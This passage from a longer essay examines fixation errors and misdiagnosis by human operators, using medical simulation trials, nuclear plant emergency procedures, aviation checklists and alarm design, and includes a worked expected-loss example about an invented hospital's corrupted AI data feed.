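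### Fixation errors and garden paths

A fixation error, in which an operator keeps to a diagnosis despite contrary evidence, often begins with a sensible assessment of what was known at the time. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods and colleagues list three patterns, which come from earlier work by De Keyser and Woods:

- "This and nothing else." The operator sticks to one explanation or plan, repeats the same action and rechecks the same readings, often while aware that nothing is improving.
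- "Everything but that." The operator considers many explanations but never the right one, and jumps from one action to another.
- "Everything is O.K." The operator explains away the signs that something is wrong.

Morrison and colleagues use a different classification, based on how people work through a problem. Jenny Rudolph, one of the three, had watched 39 anaesthesia residents treat a simulated patient whose oxygen level was falling because mucus had partly blocked the breathing tube. An asthma attack or a collapsed lung was also plausible, though there was evidence against each. She sorted the residents into four groups.

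| Group | Residents | Diagnoses considered (average) | Times they considered their favourite (average) | Treatment steps tried for a diagnosis (average) | Cleared the airway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stalled | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Vagabond | 17 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 7 |

More residents failed as vagabonds than by fixating. The vagabonds considered more diagnoses than anyone else but abandoned each after a step or two, so advice to think of more explanations would probably not have helped them. Because Rudolph grouped the residents by how they behaved, the averages partly reflect the sorting and cannot prove that completing more steps leads to success. They do suggest that some stubbornness is useful, because a doctor needs enough confidence in a diagnosis to carry out the steps that would test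 it. A later paper on the same residents, *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (2009), counts confirmation bias as helpful in some respects.

"Garden path" problems are especially likely to cause fixation. Their early cues strongly suggest a plausible but wrong answer, and the cues for the right answer arrive later and are usually weaker. The sepsis example fits because the alert about slow responses was far more conspicuous than the fall in lactate values. Johnson and colleagues, who described garden paths, attributed the resulting errors to using a method that normally works on a problem it does not suit. More knowledge of the subject would not necessarily prevent these errors.

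An operator also cannot avoid garden paths by pursuing every discrepancy. Some odd readings are false alarms, and Woods and colleagues note that an operator whose attention keeps shifting may never form a complete picture of what is happening.

### A reasonable diagnosis and a bad choice of action

An operator can be right about the most likely fault and still choose the wrong response, because the best response also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. In a simplified version of the invented hospital, a "slow response" alert always has exactly one of two causes. In 95 cases out of 100, the servers are overloaded. In the other 5, the laboratory feed is corrupt, and the bad data also slow the model down. The correct response to either fault does no harm. Withdrawing the model when the servers are overloaded does 2 units of harm, because it gives the nurses extra work. Restarting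 the servers when the feed is corrupt does 100 units of harm, because very sick patients go on getting low scores.

An engineer who assumes overload will be right 19 times out of 20. But the expected loss (the average over many such alerts) is 0.05 × 100 = 5 for restarting and only 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 for withdrawing the model. If *p* is the probability that the feed is corrupt, the expected losses are 100*p* for restarting and 2(1 − *p*) for withdrawing, so withdrawal is better whenever *p* is above 2/102, or about 2%. At 5%, the engineer should withdraw the model even though they correctly believe that the servers are probably to blame.

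This result depends on the invented costs. If a needless withdrawal cost 10 units instead of 2, withdrawing would cost 9.5 on average and restarting would be better. A hospital that withdrew its model at every slow response would also do so needlessly 19 times out of 20, and its staff might soon treat the instruction like repeated false alarms.

The engineer can do better than either fixed rule by looking at one more chart. Suppose the distribution of patients' risk scores shifts visibly in 90% of corruption cases and in 5% of overload cases. Over 2,000 alerts, the engineer should then expect the following:

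| Distribution of scores | Corrupt feed | Overloaded servers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shifted | 90 | 95 | 185 |
| Not shifted | 10 | 1,805 | 1,815 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

When the scores have shifted, the feed is corrupt in 90 cases out of 185, or about 49%. Overload is still slightly more likely, because it is much more common to begin with, but the expected loss is about 49 from restarting and about 1 from withdrawing. When the scores have not shifted, the probability of corruption drops to 10 in 1,815, or about 0.6%. That is below the 2% threshold, so the engineer should restart the servers.

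An engineer who followed the chart would miss 10 corrupt feeds at 100 units each and order 95 needless withdrawals at 2 units each. That adds up to 1,190 units, or about 0.6 per alert, compared with 1.9 for always withdrawing the model. Looking at the chart is therefore worthwhile if the time and delay amount to less than about 1.3 units per alert. A check that separated the two causes perfectly would justify up to 1.9 units. The engineer might, for example, compare a few lactate results in the laboratory's own records, including their units of measurement, with the numbers that reached the model.

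This check examines the feed, which matters because in the original example the servers were overloaded and the feed was corrupt on the same morning. An engineer who checked only the servers would have confirmed the overload and missed the lactate problem.

Checking takes time, and in an emergency someone has to decide when to stop checking. After the explosion on Apollo 13, the flight director, Glynn Lunney, repeatedly asked his controllers whether they were sure before he agreed to shut off a second of the spacecraft's three fuel cells. He later called this stalling, but he had good reason to wait, since shutting off the cell would be very hard to undo. Woods and colleagues use the episode to illustrate the choice between acting early and waiting for more information. The hospital engineer did not face that dilemma, because restarting the servers did no damage in itself. The engineer could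 have restarted them first and checked the feed straight afterwards.

### Two trials of a misleading start

In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (2021), Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues tested the effect of an early wrong diagnosis by assigning it at random. In the main part of the trial, 156 fourth-year medical students in Basel each examined a computer-controlled mannequin simulating a heart attack. A doctor speaking through the mannequin played a patient whose family physician had sent him to hospital with chest pain and shortness of breath. One group heard that the physician thought it was an emergency, another that he thought it was a heart attack, and another that he suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The script was otherwise identical. Students who heard this wrong diagnosis got five minutes instead of four so they could test it.

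Of the 52 students who had heard no diagnosis, 48 (92%) correctly diagnosed a heart attack, as did 49 of the 52 who had heard the right diagnosis (94%). Of the 52 who had heard the wrong one, only 14 (27%) got it right, and 31 repeated "pulmonary embolism". The students in this group asked no more questions than those who had heard no diagnosis, despite the extra minute, and few of their questions tested for an embolism. Lack of knowledge does not seem to have been the reason. Before the simulation, the students had listed the typical symptoms of a heart attack, and those who listed the character and spread of the pain were no more likely to ask the patient about them.

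The researchers then tried a two-group version on 44 physicians. Of the 21 who had heard no diagnosis, 20 (95%) made the right diagnosis, compared with 15 of the 23 (65%) who had heard the wrong one. The researchers had planned to recruit about 80 physicians, but the trial ended at the halfway analysis because the difference was already clear. Trials that stop early for this reason tend to overstate the effect. Experience still seemed to protect patients, since 21 of the 23 misled physicians either made the right diagnosis or ordered a 12-lead ECG, a heart tracing that would probably have exposed the mistake. Only 54% of the misled students did either.

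Some of this influence was reasonable, because a family physician's opinion is evidence. But the doctors did too little to test that opinion when the patient's answers suggested a different diagnosis.

A more recent trial found no such effect. Ferreira, Bishop and Gopalan (2025), in *The impact of the framing effect on performance in a simulated emergency*, gave 34 doctors in Pietermaritzburg, South Africa, a simulated patient much like Rudolph's, with a mucus plug in the breathing tube. All the doctors had recently passed a diploma in anaesthesia. The written handover described the patient as previously healthy for half of them and as a poorly controlled asthmatic for the rest. The researchers expected the mention of asthma to suggest bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways, and so delay the right diagnosis, but the median time to diagnosis was 240 seconds in both groups.

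The trial was too small to detect anything but a large effect, and its main measure made this worse. The simulation ended 240 seconds after the patient's oxygen began to fall, and both groups' median times were at that limit, so the medians could have differed only if most of one group had been quicker. The researchers had calculated that 17 doctors per group would be enough to detect a 15-second difference. That is true only if the times have a standard deviation of about 15 seconds, which would mean the middle half of them spanned roughly 20 seconds. The middle half actually spanned 45 seconds in one group and 78 in the other.

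The other results were in the expected direction but inconclusive. Twelve of the 17 doctors with the neutral handover considered the right cause at some point, compared with 9 of the 17 who had read about asthma. Reliably detecting a difference of that size, 18 percentage points, would take nearly 120 people in each group. By a standard calculation, reading about asthma could have lowered the share who considered the right cause by about 50 points, raised it slightly, or had any effect in between. The 30-point drop among the Basel physicians is well within that range, but the 65-point drop among the Basel students is outside it.

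The handover was also less suggestive than the one in Basel, because it gave a fact about the patient's history rather than another doctor's diagnosis. The symptoms were misleading even without it. Bronchospasm was the leading diagnosis of 8 doctors in the neutral group and 9 in the asthma group, and the examiners noticed doctors fixating in both. Removing the blocked tube would have saved the patient, but only 13 of the 34 doctors did it.

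Hospital records offer some evidence from real cases. *Evidence for anchoring bias during physician decision-making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) studied patients with heart failure who came to emergency departments short of breath. When the triage note mentioned heart failure, physicians were less likely to test for a pulmonary embolism, or slower to do so. The study covered 108,019 patients, according to the urgent-care journal JUCM, and the mention of heart failure reduced the likelihood of a test by a third, according to the trade publication Respiratory Therapy. Over the following 30 days, embolisms were equally common in patients with and without the mention, which suggests that physicians had missed some at first. But the study was not randomized, and nurses may have written "heart failure" for patients who looked more like heart failure cases. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, a reply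 to critics, Ly and Song (2023) agreed that controlled experiments would be useful.

### Does "bias" explain the error or only describe it?

Some researchers doubt that labels such as "anchoring" explain anything, because people tend to apply them only after they know a decision went wrong. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked 37 physicians to read eight cases and pick out the biases in each from a list. When a case's ending implied the diagnosis had been wrong, the physicians found an average of 3.45 biases, compared with 1.75 when it implied the diagnosis had been right. Their agreement on which biases were present was barely better than chance.

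Knowing the outcome also affects judgements of competence. van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, had 62 supervisors in the Netherlands mark the reasoning of fictional trainee doctors out of 10. Both versions of each case contained the same reasoning, including a failure to consider a second possible diagnosis, and differed only in the last paragraph, which gave the outcome. The pass mark was 6, and the average mark was 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm.

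These results are a serious problem for accident reports, and for reviews of AI incidents that conclude an engineer was "anchored" on the first alert. Even to identify a fixation error, a reviewer has to decide which cues should have changed the person's mind, and Woods and colleagues warn that hindsight distorts that judgment.

In the Basel trial, the researchers decided in advance what would count as a correct diagnosis and randomly assigned which students heard a wrong one, so the result does not depend on anyone's judgement after the event. The gap between the groups therefore shows that an early wrong diagnosis causes errors, but it does not show how. A student who repeated "pulmonary embolism" may have adjusted too little from it, looked only for evidence that supported it, or simply trusted the family physician.

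*The effect of an electronic cognitive aid*, a study of simulated emergencies during caesarean sections, attributes the error to failing to verify a first impression rather than to forming one. A reviewer can check for this failure without guessing what anyone was thinking. The alert log shows what the engineer saw and when, and the record of actions shows whether anyone examined the feed before closing the incident.

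## Which checklists and training limit the harm of a wrong diagnosis?

A written procedure can require staff to check the laboratory feed before they close the incident, a step the hospital engineer missed. This helps only if the engineer has opened that procedure, so the benefit depends largely on how operators choose a procedure and whether anything later prompts them to leave a wrong one.

### How an operator arrives at a procedure

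Operators usually find a procedure by its title, which names a fault or a symptom. They should then compare the situation with the entry conditions, which are the readings required before using the procedure. The procedure has branches, where the answer to a question determines the next steps. Burian, a NASA researcher who studies emergency checklists, calls these decision points. At a transfer, operators switch to another procedure, and they have finished when the exit condition is met.

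An operator with the wrong diagnosis can meet all of these conditions. In the invented hospital, slow responses would meet the entry condition of the slow-response runbook and a normal response time would meet its exit condition, although neither reading has anything to do with lactate.

Reactor crews follow a more formal version of the same process. According to the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, they verify that the automatic safety systems have worked, use a predefined logic to select a procedure, and then carry it out. Before Three Mile Island, the procedures were event-based, meaning that crews had to identify the accident to choose the right one. This allows the steps to be specific, but it works badly when the diagnosis is wrong, or when two faults occur together and no procedure covers both.

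After the accident, the US regulator wanted crews to be able to control an upset without first diagnosing its cause (NRC, *Task HF4*). The industry responded with symptom-based procedures, but many plants also kept using the older procedures that began with a diagnosis.

### A status check of vital functions

*Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2* (1985) details how the Farley nuclear plant in Alabama combined recovery procedures for particular accidents with monitoring of vital functions. When a reactor shut down automatically or its emergency cooling started, the crew opened a general procedure, checked the automatic equipment and worked through diagnostic questions. The answers sent them to the recovery procedure for a particular accident, and they began monitoring six vital functions as they left the general procedure. If no answer pointed to a recovery procedure, they stayed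 in the general procedure and monitored the functions anyway.

| Order | Vital function | What it means | Main readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Subcriticality | The nuclear reaction stays shut down | Reactor power and its rate of change |
| 2 | Core cooling | Enough coolant carries heat away from the fuel | Temperature where water leaves the core, coolant pressure |
| 3 | Heat sink | The steam generators can take heat from the coolant | Their water level, pressure and water supply |
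| 4 | Integrity | The reactor vessel and pipes do not crack | Coolant pressure and temperature |
| 5 | Containment | The sealed building around the reactor holds | Pressure, radiation and water level in the building |
| 6 | Inventory | The amount of coolant is within its normal range | Pressurizer level, temperature at the top of the vessel |

For each function, the crew answers a few yes-or-no questions that lead to a colour. Red means that the function is in jeopardy, and the crew must immediately drop the recovery procedure and restore the function. Orange means a severe challenge, and the crew checks the remaining functions for anything worse before dropping the recovery procedure. For yellow, the crew decides whether to act, and green needs no action. Any red outranks any orange, and a red for core cooling outranks a red for containment.

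Suppose a Farley crew had faced the leak at Three Mile Island and, like the crew there, had believed that the system was too full. Subcriticality would be green because the reactor had shut down. For core cooling, the crew would check the thermometers at the top of the core. The rating is red only if at least five of them read above 1,200°F. Five are required because a few might fail and read high. Early in the accident, fewer than five would have read above 1,200°F. The crew would then check whether the water was more than 23°F below its boiling point, and it would not be, because water was boiling in the pipes. If fewer than five thermometers read above 700°F, the rating would be yellow, and the Farley guidance is then to keep the emergency water flowing.

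The crew could reach that answer without suspecting a stuck valve. The high pressurizer level, which led the real operators to cut the flow, is not part of the core-cooling questions and appears only under inventory, the last of the six. Someone would still have to find and close the leak, but the crew would have a reason to keep replacing the lost water until then.

It is less certain how well the check would have protected the core. Responding to a yellow result is optional, and the guidance notes that boiling conditions are normal in some events, so a crew sure of its diagnosis could explain the result away. The result turns orange at 700°F and red at 1,200°F, by which time most of the liquid water has left the system. Checks on other functions require action earlier. If the water level is too low in every steam generator and no more than 377 gallons a minute are flowing in, the heat-sink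 result turns red immediately, whichever pump or valve has failed.

### Where symptom-based procedures fall short

Different accidents can produce the same symptoms. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* found that the post-1979 approach could in theory produce effective guidance, but raised these shared symptoms as a concern for any method that concentrates on a few functions. A response that restores one function can also endanger another. For instance, rapidly lowering the pressure in the steam generators helps to cool the core but can chill the reactor vessel enough to risk cracking it. Farley therefore reserved its most drastic measures for conditions the safety systems could not handle.

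The check also starts late, because it assumes that the reactor is meant to be shut down, and misleading alerts often come while a plant is still running. Owners of boiling-water reactors, another common design, also use symptom-based emergency procedures, but Nuclear Engineering International reports that they have separate procedures for responding to alarms and for abnormal events. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, note that large plants have so many complex procedures for abnormal conditions that choosing among them is hard under time pressure. They propose a screen that lists a candidate procedure's entry conditions beside the current readings, so that an operator can see which conditions the plant does not meet. They have designed this screen but have not measured whether it helps operators choose better.

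Transfers can also send a crew round in a loop. For example, the diagnostic questions may lead a crew to the procedure for a leak inside the containment building. If the crew finds normal pressure and radiation there, a step sends them back to the diagnostic questions. If the readings have not changed, the same answers lead to the same procedure again, and the crew gets no nearer to the leak even though every transfer is correct. At Farley, the parallel check offered a partial way out, because a function that deteriorated to orange or red would take the crew out of the loop. The check's fixed order should also have stopped a crew from alternating between two functions that needed opposite actions.

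Sometimes a crew cannot reach the right procedure because a reading needed to reach it never appears. This happened to the crews who faced a ruptured tube with a dead radiation alarm. It can also happen with a small or slow fault, if the reading has not yet crossed the threshold when the crew answers the question.

### Three kinds of wrong turn

Nuclear safety analysts use the term "error of commission" for an action that makes matters worse, as distinct from a failure to act. Julius and colleagues divided these errors into three types, which Choi and Lee (2020), in *A Sensor Fault-Tolerant Accident Diagnosis System*, define as follows:

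- A global misdiagnosis leads the crew to select the wrong procedure. All the later steps then belong to a different accident.
- In a local misdiagnosis the crew deliberately takes an inappropriate action, perhaps after misunderstanding a step or a reading. If the pilots of Ethiopian 302 meant to turn the electric trim back on, their error was probably of this type.
- A slip, as in the NRC's scheme, is an unintended action. It leaves the crew in the right procedure.

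Choi and Lee warn that a single faulty transition between steps, perhaps caused by a bad sensor, can make the whole diagnosis fail and lead to unnecessary or harmful actions.

In *The MDTA-based Method for Assessing Diagnosis Failures and Their Risk Impacts*, a 2005 conference paper, Kim, Jung and Son quantified one such path, in which a crew mistakes a small coolant leak for excess steam demand, a fault in which steam leaves too quickly and the coolant cools and shrinks. (The crew at Crystal River 3 made a similar mistake about shrinking coolant.) They went through the plant's diagnostic flowchart question by question and looked for three causes of taking the wrong branch: a reading that did not match the rule at that moment, an operator's error, and a failed instrument.

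They estimated that the crew had a 0.64% chance of making this misdiagnosis. After making it, the crew would have a 2% chance of stopping the emergency pumps too early and would certainly fail to begin the rapid cooldown that could have let other pumps take over. Their model used a rate of 0.003 small leaks a year, so this path would lead to core damage about once in 2.6 million years of operation (0.003 × 0.0064 × 0.02 a year). This path accounted for nearly all of the added risk from misdiagnosis, which raised the plant's total estimated frequency of core damage by 5.4%.

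The result depends heavily on the 2% figure, which comes from expert judgement and older estimation methods. The operators at Three Mile Island did cut the flow, although their procedures and training encouraged it. By the same arithmetic, the plant's total risk would rise by about half if a misled crew stopped the pumps 20% of the time.

In *A Procedure for the Analysis of Errors of Commission*, however, Julius and colleagues (1995) judged the potential for significant errors of this kind to be low at the plant they studied. They credited the plant's procedures, duplicated instruments, operating practices and control board layout. The two analyses do not necessarily conflict, because misdiagnosis can account for a noticeable share of a plant's risk even when the total risk is low.

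### Steps from memory

Airline pilots have much less time than reactor crews, so they memorise the first steps for a few emergencies and then turn to a written checklist. PRISM's *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023), a consultancy's briefing, lists engine fire or severe damage, rapid loss of cabin pressure, smoke and runaway trim as the most common of these emergencies. Smoke is a symptom, and a crew can act on it without knowing what is burning. The FAA's 2006 instruction to 737 crews about oxygen masks also lets them act on a symptom without knowing its cause.

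Putting on a mask is a good step to memorise because it does almost no harm if the diagnosis is wrong, whereas shutting down an engine can do much more. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) had crews deal with an engine shutdown in a simulator, some working from memory and others from a checklist. Their results suggested that performing the steps from memory discourages crews from gathering information and may lead to dangerous errors. They worried that electronic checklists could have the same effects if they encourage pilots to rely on the checklist's displayed status instead of looking at the system itself.

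An earlier experiment, reported in *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991), also found evidence of a possible drawback to automating all the checking. Twelve airline crews flew a routine four-leg trip in a NASA simulator, using a paper checklist, an electronic one that they had to acknowledge item by item, or an electronic one that marked items complete by itself.

### Checklists that the alert opens

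On the Boeing 777, a fault message puts the matching checklist in a queue on a cockpit screen. *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) lists 15 errors that pilots make with paper checklists and describes the 777 feature that addresses each one. Five of the errors concern the choice and order of steps.

| Error with a paper checklist | What the 777's electronic checklist does |
| --- | --- |
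| The crew skips an item | Highlights the unfinished item and withholds the "complete" message |
| The crew uses the wrong emergency checklist for the alert | Queues the checklist that matches the fault message |
| The crew follows the wrong branch | Moves the highlight to the right branch |
| The crew performs the wrong steps when related failures call for conflicting actions | Collects the correct steps in one checklist and suppresses checklists for the side effects |
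| The crew omits every normal checklist for a phase of flight | Does not prevent it |

The list includes choosing the wrong checklist, but Boorman describes this narrowly as an incorrect checklist "for the annunciated condition", meaning the condition named in the alert. The system ensures that the checklist matches the alert. If the alert is misleading, the crew gets the wrong checklist sooner and loses the few seconds of searching in which someone might have had doubts. On the 737 MAX, which displayed messages about airspeed and altitude, a linked checklist would presumably have offered the procedures for those side effects and left the pilots to think of the stabilizer themselves.

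Suppressing checklists for side effects is more promising, because it deals with alerts that are accurate but distract the crew from the failure that caused them. It can work only for combinations of failures that the designers foresaw and the aircraft can recognise. A single bad sensor that imitates several failures at once is much harder to handle.

Boorman also estimated how many accidents electronic checklists might have prevented. Two Boeing analysts chose 81 accidents from 1978 to 2001 in which checklist errors might have played a part. For each accident, they multiplied the probability that the crew had made such an error by the probability that an electronic checklist would have prevented the accident. The products added up to 15.2 accidents for the 777's system and 8.3 for a stand-alone version with no link to the alerts. The stand-alone version also could not sense whether a pilot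 had moved the right switch, so the difference does not isolate the value of automatic selection.

The analysts estimated the probabilities using their own judgement, which Boorman acknowledges was not unbiased. The sum also counts the accidents prevented without subtracting any that an electronic checklist might cause. A literature review, *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists*, concludes that these systems have reduced some errors and introduced new ones. In *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*, Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues find that human errors remain common with current versions and propose a design in which automation handles the checklist. This could give a busy crew more time to think, but it would also give a misleading alert even more influence over the response.

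### An aid that works only after the diagnosis

Hospitals have borrowed the idea of emergency checklists from aviation. In a German trial, reported in *The effect of an electronic cognitive aid on the management of ST-elevation* (St.Pierre, Luetcke and colleagues, 2017), 20 anaesthetic teams treated a simulated patient who had a heart attack during a caesarean section. Ten teams worked from memory, while the other ten had an electronic aid covering 36 emergencies and were told to use it once they had made a diagnosis.

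The aid improved treatment among the teams that recognised the heart attack. They completed 67 of 72 tasks from the medical guidelines (93%), compared with 62 of 90 (69%) for teams working from memory. Six of the eight teams with the aid, but none of the ten without it, considered whether the patient's spinal anaesthetic made a blood thinner unsafe. The aid did not make teams call the cardiac laboratory sooner, probably because they already knew the call was urgent.

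The missing two teams had decided that amniotic fluid had entered the patient's bloodstream, a different emergency with some of the same signs. They carried out none of the critical steps for a heart attack. The researchers had planned to exclude any team with the wrong diagnosis, which was reasonable for a study of treatment, but it means the 93% covers only teams that diagnosed correctly. If the two teams are each counted as completing none of their nine guideline tasks, the result for the aid falls to 67 of 90, or 74%, and most of its advantage disappears. This is the harshest way to count, since the teams may have done something routine such as giving oxygen.

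The aid probably did not cause the two errors, but it offered no help at the point where the teams went wrong. If two of the 20 teams were going to make this mistake with or without the aid, chance alone would have put both in the same group about 47% of the time.

### How a crew can find its own mistake

Pilots learn a routine for alarms that gives them some time to reconsider. In the review *Safety in Healthcare*, whose contributors include an Air France captain, Fuzier, Izard and colleagues (2023) explain that the first lesson is to do nothing for a few seconds and breathe. For less urgent alarms, one pilot then flies the aircraft and handles the radio while the other deals with the fault. Pilots should silence an alarm only after identifying its cause, which lets it sound again for a new fault. After the immediate actions, some airlines have the crew review the situation under the headings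 time, facts, options, risks, decision, execution and checking.

A review of this kind can become a scheduled re-diagnosis if the crew uses it to ask what should have changed by now if the original diagnosis were right. For example, a crew that thinks a reactor is too full should expect its pressure to hold up as the level rises, so a falling pressure is a reason to start again. Setting the time in advance matters because people who feel sure of a diagnosis see no need to reopen it. Farley's monitoring has a somewhat similar effect, since the crew has to keep checking the same six functions whatever it believes.

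But if the same people ask the question, they may reach the same answer. St.Pierre and colleagues saw on video that the two mistaken teams consistently looked for information that supported their theory, even with the heart tracing and the high blood pressure in front of them. A colleague who has not heard the theory is more likely to be right. The Basel physicians were wrong 35% of the time after a wrong suggestion and 5% of the time without one. At those rates, a misled physician and an uninformed colleague would both be wrong less than 2% of the time if their errors were independent.

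The real figure would be higher, because both people would see the same confusing symptoms and would still have to settle any disagreement. The calculation suggests giving the second person the readings and the times, and asking what they think before telling them the current diagnosis. Ordinary cross-checks in aviation serve another purpose. One pilot sets a heading or an altitude and the other confirms it, which is a good way to catch a slip. This check can miss a wrong diagnosis that both pilots share, because the second pilot may correctly confirm that the first has moved the switch the wrong checklist calls for.

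Operators also have to take in questions from outsiders. The captain of Helios 522 did not take in the ground engineer's question about the pressurization panel, though he may already have been too short of oxygen for a better routine to help.

### Training for ambiguous faults

Before Three Mile Island, US reactor crews trained mostly for emergencies caused by a single failure, such as one ruptured tube. A crew that has met each fault only in its textbook form gets plenty of practice at carrying out procedures but little at choosing between them. In *Cognitive Skill Training for Nuclear Power Plant Operational Decision Making* (1994), Mumaw, Swatzler and colleagues reviewed 19 techniques for teaching judgement and found that the effective ones shared several features. Trainees need a model of how an expert would handle the problem and should evaluate their own performance against it. They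 should work actively on the task, with enough support at first that they can eventually manage all of it, and with some help in handling the mental workload.

Training for misleading alerts would include faults with missing, late or contradictory signs, followed by a discussion of when each trainee could first have doubted the diagnosis. The simulated tube rupture with its radiation alarm disabled would make a suitable exercise. Trainees would also need some sessions in which the obvious explanation is correct, or they might learn to distrust every first alarm.

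Whether such training reduces misdiagnosis is largely untested. Mumaw and colleagues drew their training features from research on learning and did not run a trial with reactor crews. Fuzier and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which crew resource management, a type of communication and teamwork training that began in aviation, improved teamwork in healthcare. They also cite studies that found better performance and fewer errors among anaesthetic teams, but they do not report how many wrong diagnoses the teams avoided or corrected. Good teamwork may make it easier for a junior colleague to object, but it may also help a team carry out the wrong treatment more smoothly.

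### Compliance and judgement

People who run hazardous systems disagree about how closely operators should follow procedures. The first argument for strict compliance is that trained people often leave out steps. In 1987 the crew of an MD-80 at Detroit skipped the taxi checklist, took off without setting the flaps and crashed, killing 156 people. The FAA (2023) describes the minutes before taxiing as full of interruptions, and a NASA study found this the third most error-prone phase of a flight. The German teams who worked from memory missed nearly a third of the guideline tasks, although they had the right diagnosis. A fixed procedure also lets colleagues see when someone departs from it, which is much harder when everyone is improvising.

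Those who favour judgement reply that following a procedure already requires it. Mumaw and colleagues reviewed studies of reactor crews in emergencies and concluded that crews form their own picture of the situation even when they follow procedures. They use it to decide which readings matter, anticipate what will happen next and spot harmful side effects before they act. In a severe accident, crews have to depend on that picture even more because the instruments may be unreliable and the guidance less exact. Procedure writers also cannot foresee every combination of faults.

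The Three Mile Island accident supports arguments both for following procedures and for using independent judgement. The operators were following a written limit when they cut the water, and more independent thought might have saved the core. But they used their own judgement when they explained away the hot pipe, which, under another procedure, was a sign of an open valve.

Farley's rules gave the crew less choice when more was at stake. After a yellow result, the crew could either continue its recovery procedure or restore the function, but after a red one it had to stop what it was doing, however confident it was in its diagnosis.

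## How can alarms be designed to point to the more serious failure?

Operators usually choose a procedure in response to an alarm, so a better alarm could prevent some wrong choices. It has to indicate that something has changed, what has changed, how urgent it is and what to do about it. The horn on Helios 522 clearly indicated only that something had changed.

The US rule on flight-crew alerts covers all four. Under its current text, in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), an alert must give pilots the information they need to identify the condition and decide on any action, and pilots must be able to notice and understand it even when several alerts appear at once. The FAA replaced the 1977 rule with this text in January 2011 because alerting technology had moved on from separate coloured lights. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive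 (HSE), gives process plants similar principles. Every alarm should have a defined response, and operators should have time to complete it before the situation gets worse.

Mumaw, in *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents*, examined 46 airliner accidents and major incidents from 1998 to 2014 and found that alerting had failed the crew in some way in 42 of them. Some events involved two hazards, so there were 54 hazards in total.

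| Where alerting failed | Hazards | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No alert sounded or appeared | 17 | Airspeed fell too low (8 cases) |
| The crew did not seem to notice the alert | 11 | The crew flew on towards high ground (5 cases) |
| The crew did not understand it | 6 | Loss of cabin pressure (1 case) |
| The crew chose the wrong action | 16 | Wrong response to a stall warning (9 cases) |
| The crew gave it too low a priority | 0 | None |
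| The crew carried out the right action badly | 4 | Poor recovery from a near-stall (4 cases) |

Mumaw's count of zero cases under priority is probably due partly to how the cases were sorted. The five crews who kept flying towards high ground with a warning active may have been absorbed in something else, and another analyst could have put their cases under priority. Like other accident reviews, Mumaw's leaves out the flights on which alerts worked.

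The largest group of hazards has no alert at all, so ranking or grouping alerts cannot fix it. Mumaw attributes this partly to designers who assumed that pilots were already watching their speed and bank angle. From the early 1980s, Boeing showed equipment failures on one central display, but alerts about the aircraft's flight path remained a mixture of voices, sounds and lights in different places.

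### Distinct signals

The most direct way to fix an ambiguous alarm is to give each condition its own signal. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), a non-binding guide to meeting the agency's rule on crew alerts, advises that any sound with several meanings should come with a light, message or vibration that identifies the condition. The most urgent warnings, such as a warning of ground ahead, should have their own voice message or tone and their own display in front of each pilot. Manufacturers should also look for alerts that a crew could dangerously misread. For example, a fire warning for one engine must not look like a warning for another.

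A distinct signal identifies a condition, but the condition may have several causes. Stanton's 1994 chapter *Alarm initiated activities* gives the example of an alarm for an overheated pump. The pump may be faulty, the tank that feeds it may be empty, the pipe may be blocked or leaking, or someone may have left a valve closed. The alarm is equally clear in every case. The "slow response" alert in the invented hospital was also distinct, but it still led the engineer to the wrong fault.

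People can also learn only a limited number of signals. Stanton points out that operators have to remember what a tone means, whereas speech carries more information but is gone once heard. A plant with hundreds of alarm conditions cannot give each one a memorable sound, so it has to identify most of them in writing.

### Ranking by consequence and time

The US flight-crew rule has three levels of alert. The crew must notice and respond to a warning immediately, notice a caution immediately and respond later, and notice an advisory, to which they may need to respond later. Warnings are red, cautions are amber or yellow, and both must reach the crew through at least two senses. Process plants usually rank an alarm by how bad the consequences of inaction would be and how much time the operator has to act, according to *Alarm Management By the Numbers* by VanCamp, who works for Emerson, a seller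 of control systems.

Ranking alerts this way helps when the most noticeable signal is not the most important. Suppose the invented hospital had alerts for both slow responses and a sudden shift in lactate values. An eight-second delay does little harm, but a falsely low score could kill a patient within hours, so the lactate alert would appear at the top of the screen even if it arrived second.

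But engineers assign most ranks in advance, one alarm at a time, and an alarm with mild direct consequences may be the only sign of a serious fault. VanCamp advises ranking alarms by their direct consequences, because engineers who assume that every later safeguard will also fail end up calling nearly everything critical. That seems right as a general policy, but it would have done little to help the operators at Three Mile Island. A hot pipe beyond the relief valve has only slight direct consequences, and a ranking drawn up before the accident could easily have put a high pressurizer level near the top, which would have reinforced the operators' mistake.

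Ranking alerts by urgency can also delay the more important one. The FAA advises playing one sound at a time and letting a more urgent alert interrupt a less urgent one. This keeps the sounds intelligible, but if the ranking does not suit the situation, the crew hears about the lesser problem first. The guidance therefore allows ranks to change with the phase of flight. If the interrupted alert matters to safety and needs immediate attention, the crew must have another effective way to receive it.

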